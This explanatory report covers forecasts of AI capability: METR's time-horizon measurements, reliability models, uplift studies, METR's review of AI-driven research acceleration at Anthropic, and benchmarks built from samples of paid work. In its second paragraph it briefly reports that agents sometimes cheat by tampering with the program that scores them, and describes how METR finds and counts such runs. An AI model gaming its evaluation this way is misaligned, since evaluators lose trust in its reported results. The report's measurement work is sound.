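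METR also needs tasks that a model fails, or it can't measure how far that model is ahead of the others. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the collection, which is why its range runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. In April 2026 Lee thought it was impossible to tell whether the acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical accident. The November figures suggest it was real, although METR had to change its tasks to get them.

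Agents sometimes cheat, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. METR searches for such runs with software and then has several people review them. How it counts them can greatly change the result. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of the same length, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if METR leaves those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a β of 0.6, counting cheating as success makes the time horizon 2.7 times as long as counting it as failure. Because of this problem, METR published three values instead of one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

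In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but objects on more basic grounds. He thinks it makes little sense to measure how hard a problem is for a machine by how long it takes a person. One task, writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones, has a recorded human time of 23 hours 37 minutes, but it is not necessarily harder for AI than one that takes people ten hours.

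Marcus is clearly right about individual tasks, because GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks are uneven. On average, though, human time predicts success better than he allows. The logarithm of human time explains 83% of the variation in tasks' average success rates across the models that Kwa and colleagues tested. Fithian found that the relationship is close to a straight line except for a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

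### Working reliably

An employer would rarely accept an agent that fails half the time, so the 80% or 99% horizon is often more relevant than the 50% one. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from one to the other in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, however far it has got. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

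chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is 0.0145 times its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

Measured 80% horizons have usually been shorter than Ord's model implies. Kwa and colleagues found that they were between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The constant failure rate in Ord's model would have given an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

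The probable explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent had a half-life of 25 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half, each group would follow Ord's rule exactly. Combined, however, they would give a 50% horizon of about 3.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 41 minutes, because the agent would soon start failing the harder tasks. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be 0.2, close to what Kwa and colleagues measured. Ord's model may therefore describe how an agent fails at one type of work, but it is too optimistic for a mixture.

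If the ratio stays constant, demanding more reliability delays every milestone by a fixed number of doublings:

| Reliability required | Extra doublings | Delay at four months each | Delay at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, with Ord's ratio of 0.32 | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 80%, with Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 99%, with Ord's ratio of 0.0145 | 6.1 | 24 months | 43 months |

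METR hasn't measured 99% horizons. Doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. METR expects these horizons to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at about the same rate since 2019. Opus 4.5 looked like a break in that pattern, but a few months later Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 4 hours, according to Naam's reading of METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026).

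Records of real work also raise concerns about reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Drawing METR's curve through each pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Both 80% values are rough because they lie far below the task lengths used to draw the curves, but they suggest that agents were improving at long tasks much faster than they were becoming reliable on short ones.

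Naam also estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and nine minutes for Google. He calculates that horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. He argues that this gap is growing, so the famous charts are badly misleading about real work. His case is strong at 80% reliability but weaker at 50%, because OpenAI's agents improved almost as fast on real tasks as METR's trend. The remaining difference, between 2.2 hours and a working week, is a factor of 18, the top of the range METR found between contractors and insiders. Much of the difference may therefore come from timing researchers who already know the code.

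### Will the doublings get faster?

The original timelines model for *AI 2027*, which Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic published in April 2025, forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, a milestone close to the later Automated Coder (AC). One of its two methods estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, then added guesses for how long each remaining difference between that test and real work would take to overcome. The other extrapolated METR's time horizon until it reached a length they judged sufficient for a superhuman coder. In many of the simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon grew faster than exponentially.

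A pseudonymous writer called titotal criticized both methods in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The most damaging point concerned the assumption that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of that period, almost regardless of how capable AI is today.

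This curve takes 28 months to go from 15 minutes to 167 hours. Starting from one second, a level 900 times lower, adds only 11 months, for a total of 39. Under ordinary exponential growth, the lower start would add 44 months. The forecast therefore depends little on its main measurement, the starting task length. Extended backwards, the curve also implies that ten doublings earlier, each doubling took about 13 months, far longer than METR had found. titotal also noticed that a widely shared graph didn't show the curve the model used.

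Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but he defended the shape of the curve. His main argument, later built into the AI Futures Model, was that the horizon must eventually become infinite. He also thought that going from one-year to two-year tasks would require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can run a year-long project has already learned to plan, delegate and recover from mistakes.

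This is a reasonable argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, but it doesn't show when. The change could begin when the horizon is a day or when it is ten years, and titotal mainly objected that the model assumed it had already begun. Long projects might also be harder to learn than Lifland expects, because each months-long attempt gives developers only one result to train on.

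METR fitted several curves to the task lengths of models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential matched the data much better than a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date. The doubling time has since fallen, as Lifland would expect. But it would also have fallen if growth had sped up only once, when developers began training models to reason, and then stayed exponential at the faster rate. The data cover only a few years and are too noisy to distinguish these explanations.

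A comparison in the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) shows how quickly the evidence on a forecast can seem to reverse. A commenter took the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* to predict an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, and thought GPT-5's 25 minutes was strong evidence against it. Opus 4.5's 27 minutes that November seemed to confirm this. By Naam's figures, Mythos Preview then reached 4 hours early in 2026, only months later than the line predicted.

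For the next milestone the dispute hardly matters. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon and a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Horizon to reach | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 7 months | 7 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 16 months |
| 100 working years | 44 months | 26 months |
| Unlimited | never | 36 months |

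A forecaster who thinks a month-long horizon is enough to automate coding can therefore ignore the shape of the curve, but if they think it takes a horizon of many years, the shape can matter more to their forecast than any of METR's measurements.

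## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Because nobody could settle the shape of the time-horizon curve, some forecasters turned to a measure more closely related to the event they want to predict. This measure is *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a team's work. A programmer with an uplift of 2x gets twice as much done in a day, while 1x means AI makes no difference. Forecasters can easily ask people to estimate their own uplift, but the answers can be badly wrong.

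### What developers felt and what METR measured

Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a randomised trial of AI coding tools that METR ran in spring 2025. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects picked 246 tasks from their to-do lists, splitting the larger ones into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

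In METR's trial, tasks took developers 19% longer, relative to their advance estimates, when they could use AI. Yet the developers thought AI had made them 20% more productive, an uplift of 1.2x, when their actual uplift was about 0.84x (1 ÷ 1.19). They made their estimates before they knew which tasks they would do with AI, so general optimism can't explain the result. They did know when they were using AI, which is unavoidable in such a trial. The tools were those of early 2025, and the developers knew their code unusually well, so the 19% is a poor guide to newer AI. The developers' error in judging their own uplift matters more here, because forecasters still rely on such self-reports.

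METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The new developers took about 4% less time with AI, an uplift of 1.04x, with a range from 15% less time to 9% more. METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher, because the trial lost some of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Developers who expect AI to cut a task from a day to an hour have good reason not to enter it in a trial that may randomly assign them to do it without AI. This problem will get worse as AI improves, and METR is redesigning the trial.

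Surveys can include those people, but they bring back the problem of self-assessment. In METR's 2026 survey of AI use, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. An early look at respondents' public work also suggested that some of the highest claims were exaggerated. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the company's staff survey for similar reasons, and also for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

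Counting output is a way to estimate the speedup from AI without relying on people's opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies an uplift of more than 2x for Anthropic's researchers from coding agents alone. For example, if research output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would double it. But Kwa has to assume that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the increase in useful code is only fourfold, and the uplift in this example falls to 1.6x. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

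### Extrapolating uplift and revenue

In August 2026, AI Futures Project made uplift its preferred way of forecasting an Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AIs. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1, which is what AI adds to normal speed, grows exponentially:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

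Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026 and 20x when the Automated Coder arrives, with AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) doubling every 5 months. That contribution must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

Kokotajlo chose 2x by weighing widely differing estimates. METR's second trial gave 1.04x to 1.2x, and Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 gave an average of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. METR's first trial can't serve as a starting point because it found that AI slowed work down, which makes uplift minus 1 negative.

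The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Part of the jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and adjusting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months because Greenblatt and his own colleague Eli Lifland thought growth was slower. METR's survey suggests even slower growth. A rise from 1.3x to 2x in a year means a doubling every seven months, although METR asked about the value of people's work, which can grow at a different rate from speed.

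The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None (2x now, 5-month doubling, 20x at AC) | 21 |
| Uplift now is 1.04x | 44 |
| Uplift now is 1.2x | 33 |
| Uplift now is 4x | 13 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 7 months | 30 |
| An Automated Coder needs 32x | 25 |

With uplift, the forecast depends less on the threshold chosen for an Automated Coder than it does with the time horizon. Forecasters disagree by a factor of many thousands about the time horizon required, but raising the required uplift from 20x to the 32x in the group's full model adds only four months. The estimate of current uplift matters more. Lowering it from 2x to 1.04x adds almost two years, though the resulting forecast of 44 months is too pessimistic, because METR measured the tools of late 2025 and Kokotajlo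 treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

Exaggeration by employees distorts forecasts less if it stays constant. If staff always report double AI's true contribution, the estimated doubling time is still correct and the forecast date is off by only one doubling time. If they exaggerate more as they grow more enthusiastic, the estimated trend is wrong too.

The revenue method relates AI companies' revenue to AI capability. So far, the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved an Automated Coder, finds the matching ECI score, and estimates when AI will reach it. If the guess were ten times today's revenue (an invented figure), AI would need another 15 points, which would take about a year at the August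 2026 pace.

Companies measure their revenue far more exactly than anyone measures uplift, but revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. Todd adds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic drove the recent acceleration in revenue while it was catching up with OpenAI, so its growth may slow now that it has caught up. AI Futures Project already allows for some slowing. Anthropic's revenue has grown 10x a year for several years, but the group's middle estimates of current growth are 5x to 7x.

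Kokotajlo got basically the same date from the time horizon, uplift and revenue, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because he supplied the guesses for all three. The group admits that its members may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own inputs.

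### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders had to rely on the figures companies published. That changed somewhat on 5 November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). At Anthropic's invitation, METR examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and counts of merged code. Its researchers also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not on the most sensitive subjects, and Anthropic withheld a few items. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

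The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, make a large difference to how that trend looks. The company's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7x, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its own figure is higher because it includes newer models. With the public models alone, one could still describe a single jump at Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace otherwise, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

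Most of the METR staff on the project concluded from this and other evidence that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x, and they still disagreed among themselves.

They attributed "perhaps ≈80%" of the current speed-up to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises the argument that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that none of them explains why it lasted. METR still thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees told METR that AI mostly assists their research and rarely does it alone, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work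 would soon matter more.

The staff's own estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because making individuals faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. If the estimates were taken literally, Kokotajlo's formula would put an Automated Coder about four months away, since going from 12x to 20x takes less than one doubling.

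Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it should.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying they protected commercial secrets and kept other companies from copying whatever had caused the acceleration. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

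The redactions make the 80% much harder to assess than the 1.9x, because anyone can debate a benchmark trend, but only METR and Anthropic have seen the evidence for how much credit belongs to AI rather than everything else. METR's access still makes its estimate better evidence than Anthropic's public account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration.

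The threshold is met when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that she thinks the company already has. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation and didn't see the unredacted report.

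### How the estimate moved forecasts to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's estimate into an *AI-attributable acceleration* of 1.7x, the factor by which AI's own contribution speeds up overall AI progress. They attributed 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress to AI, measured on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. If AI accounted for only half of the doubling, the figure would be 1.4x. If AI accounted for 80% but the overall speed-up were 1.3x, the bottom of METR's range, it would be 1.2x.

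Speeding up AI progress 1.7x overall takes much more than making employees work 1.7 times as fast, because progress also depends on chips. In METR's simpler timelines model with middle inputs, software efficiency would have to grow about 30x a year instead of 5x for effective compute to grow 1.7 times as fast (on a logarithmic scale) without extra chips. That would take roughly 35 times as much research labour.

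Even Anthropic's enthusiastic employees claimed only 12x. Research may gain more from labour than the model's middle values imply. With the exponent on labour at 0.35 instead of 0.21, an increase of about 8x is enough. Or METR's estimate may be too high. An acceleration of 1.2x from AI would need only about four times as much labour, which fits the earlier surveys far better.

The result surprised almost everyone who had made a forecast. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that the acceleration would reach 1.7x by November. thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

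Lifland and his co-authors then forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which would let a company do without its human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest dates, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. All of these forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change, and the authors supported it with several quick calculations:

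| What they extended or adjusted | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Growth in AI's research taste at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| The growing amount of uplift that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| The labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

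The first two rows assume that automation won't speed progress up any further. In the third, the earlier date assumes that all the speed-up from AI has come in the past year, while the later one assumes that the staff's reports are accurate. The fourth row may be too early if staff exaggerate, or too late if uplift grows faster than exponentially, as the authors suspect it will.

The paper also uses a toy model by Tom Davidson, which gives superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep speeding up its own research without additional chips. Cotra's naive extrapolation gives a similar date if the acceleration compounds. Forecasters disagree about whether it will, and both calculations assume it, so neither is evidence for it.

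The last row of the table has a more subtle problem. Keeping only the simulations that match 1.7x treats METR's estimate as exact, but METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x. Suppose 4 simulations in 100 have an acceleration near 1.7x and 30 have one near 1.3x, and METR's evidence is three times as likely if the faster figure is true. (All these numbers except the 4 are invented.) The faster group then gets a weight of 12 and the slower group 30, so most of the probability stays with slower progress. The forecast moved later when the simulations also had to match an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026.

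Lifland and his co-authors published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, although they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. They looked into why their model had missed the acceleration but found no firm answer. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the forecaster can reasonably conclude that the model was wrong, but that also makes its filtered output harder to trust. The simple extrapolations don't have this weakness, but they share much of their evidence because nearly all of it comes from Anthropic.

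### Checkable tasks, a slow start and a single company

METR's 1.9x measures progress on tasks that software can score, but much of real research can't be scored that way. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

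AI is much better at software tasks that are easy to check than at the ordinary work of AI companies. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' work than on METR's. Together, these estimates imply a 40- to 60-fold gap. Ramez Naam's estimates from company records were similar, but he thinks the gap is growing, while Redwood Research saw no rapid growth in the part between METR's tasks and the companies' own. Automated tests also overstate how useful AI's code is. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of bug fixing.

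AI may still have sped up research despite these gaps, because much of an AI researcher's work is programming, which is checkable. But the gaps suggest another possible cause of a 1.9x rise in benchmark scores. A company that trains its models harder on checkable tasks will see its scores climb faster, even if AI has done little of the research. METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the rise to AI, but it lists both the focus on checkable tasks and causes other than AI among the reasons its estimate could be too high. It also says the estimate could be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the benchmark index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were.

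METR's figure is also a ratio, so a slow baseline period inflates it. METR thinks Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace were 25% higher than the one METR measured, the same recent progress would give 1.5x instead of 1.9x. The choice of baseline also matters for Cotra's reading of the threshold, which requires twice the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI helped much.

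The choice of when the faster trend began has a similar effect. After Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, Anthropic's own figures gave a speed-up of 1.9x if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3x if it began one model later. The case for an acceleration then depended heavily on one model, and Todd suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. The later models and METR's finding on compute have since made that explanation much less likely.

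The hardest doubt to dismiss is that METR studied only Anthropic. In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that the best public ECI score was growing by 15 points a year, about the same as the average since September 2024, so the pace of improvement in released models across the industry had not doubled. The public index can't include unreleased models, which may be why. But Anthropic may also have been catching up with OpenAI, and a company that is catching up can double its own pace without making the industry's best models improve any faster. OpenAI's records show its agents completing more of its researchers' tasks unaided, which suggests that AI helps there as well, but they don't measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving as a result.

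The public index should help separate these explanations once companies release their newer models. If the whole frontier has sped up as much as Anthropic has, the best score should rise by about 14 points in six months, compared with seven or eight at the old pace. Companies that hold models back for safety reasons would delay the answer, because unreleased models don't count toward the public score.

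## Trials of AI on samples of paid work

Nearly all the evidence from inside AI companies concerns programming and AI research, which are a small part of paid work. To learn about the rest, researchers have collected samples of ordinary computer work, given them to AI and asked people to judge the results. Success rates vary widely between these trials. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 did as well as a professional on about 39% of the tasks in one trial and on less than 2% in another.

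### Text tasks from hundreds of occupations

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, reports the trial with the widest range of occupations. The researchers started with 18,786 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the 63% on which it estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, in about 150 words that had to include all the necessary information. The July 2026 version covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

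Five language models answered each example in at most 700 words. They came from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025. The judges were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They didn't know that AI had written the answers. They first confirmed the example was realistic, then rated each answer from 1 to 9 as a manager would. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. Of the 60,845 ratings, 60% were 7 or higher, 50% were 8 or higher, and 27% were 9.

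Mertens and colleagues then related success, meaning a rating of at least 7, to the time the task takes a person:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

This is the kind of curve METR fits to estimate time horizons, but it is much flatter. Its slope is −0.27, whereas Mertens and colleagues got −1.08 when they fitted the same equation to METR's data. The table shows the effect of this difference, assuming for comparison that both curves give the same success rate at 100 minutes.

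| Time the task takes a person | Success with a slope of −0.27 | Success with a slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 83% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 62% |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 55% | 35% |

The slope of AI's success rate against task length determines how workers would experience progress. If it is steep, AI can quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, while much longer tasks remain out of reach. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. If it is flat, better AI raises success rates a little on tasks of every length, which they call a rising tide. They found a rising tide in almost every group of occupations. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

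On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. By METR's measure, the length of task they could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This is faster than METR's own trend mostly because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small gain in success equals a large gain in task length. The success rate is only about two percentage points lower for each doubling of length, compared with about eight in METR's data. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

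They checked several possible explanations for the flat slope. Removing METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its steep curve, and errors in the reported task times would have to be implausibly large to explain it. They think the likeliest reason is that most of METR's tasks have one right answer, unlike most of theirs. Another possible reason is that the long tasks are closer to the short ones than the reported times suggest. An engineer who says a task takes 20 hours probably spends much of that time finding out what the 150-word prompt already supplied, and 700 words is little to produce in 20 hours.

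### The projection for 2030

Given the slope and the doubling time, the odds of success grow by a factor of about 1.43 a year. At that rate, a 60% success rate (odds of 1.5 to 1) rises to about 93% (almost 13 to 1) after six years. Using their full model, Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient quality, with success rates of 88% to 97% depending on the task's length. The range is 85% to 96% for work as good as an average worker's and 78% to 91% for better work.

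The researchers call this an upper bound because it assumes that AI keeps improving as fast as it did in recent years. Computing power for the best models has grown by several orders of magnitude and may become too expensive to keep increasing, algorithmic progress may be slowing, and chips are approaching physical limits. The measured trend also covers only about 15 months. The projected success rates lie near the top of the curve, where the researchers have few observations. However, a differently shaped curve gave similar results.

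"Upper bound" is too strong, however. The newest model in the trial dates from August 2025, and success could rise faster than the trend if AI is now speeding up its own development, as METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests. A success rate of 97% wouldn't mean that AI could do 97% of all work, because GPT-4 had filtered out 37% of O*NET's tasks before the trial began.

### Work compared with a professional's

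In the other two trials, AI had to produce files that a client or manager might receive, and judges compared them with a professional's work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. People in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

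For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by AI and by a person, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the person in 47.6% of comparisons. The professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time.

GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026). Later results are harder to compare. OpenAI left GDPval out of the results table in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September announcement of that model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, uses GDPval's tasks to rank models against each other instead of against people. On its scale, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, which means it would lose roughly 56% of direct comparisons. Yet it scored about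 90 points higher than its predecessor on a test of projects that last several weeks. GDPval's shorter tasks may no longer be a good way to track the best models.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set a much harder test in *Remote Labor Index*. They bought finished work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added some from elsewhere, collecting 240 projects that included animated advertisements, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. The projects had taken an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. Each AI agent received the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then judged, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it was at least as good as the freelancer's.

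The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. These were cheaper than average, making up 1.2% of the total price of all the projects. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete. Failures included an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and the newsletter Import AI (2026) give the top score as 16.1%. The figures may differ only in whether they include the ten projects the researchers made public, since 38 of 240 is 15.8% and 37 of 230 is 16.1%.

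That increase is far too large to be chance, but better models may not account for all of it. In the first trials, agents had one hour per project. In July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised their work until it approved it or the budget ran out. More time can't be the main explanation, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and scored only about 4%. If the odds of success kept growing as fast as they did between October 2025 and July 2026, AI would complete half the projects by early 2027. This extrapolation deserves little confidence because it uses only two results, from agents with different tools, but it is much steeper than the trend Mertens and colleagues found.

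Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), more than the average freelancer charged. The real cost is lower if most projects used less than the limit, but it should also include the cost of someone's time to find the acceptable results.

### Why success rates differ so much

GPT-5 scored about 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so the difference must come from the tasks, the tools or the judging.

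| | *Crashing Waves* | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 10.6 hours | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Who wrote the task | GPT-5, from official task lists | Professionals | Freelancers, from past projects |
| What AI produces | Up to 700 words | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides | Mostly images, video, audio and 3D models |
| Standard | Usable without edits | At least as good as a professional's | Acceptable to a client and at least as good as a freelancer's |
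| First result | 60%, average of 41 models | 47.6%, best model | 2.5%, best model |
| Latest result | Just over 70% on 90-minute tasks (2025 models) | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

**Length.** The low scores on the Remote Labor Index seem to be due more to the type of work than to the length of the projects, since AI is weaker at operating design software and checking how the result looks than at writing. Success falls as tasks get longer within GDPval but not within the Remote Labor Index, so the Center for AI Safety declined to calculate time horizons from the index. The agents tested on it still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some programming projects that would take people hours.

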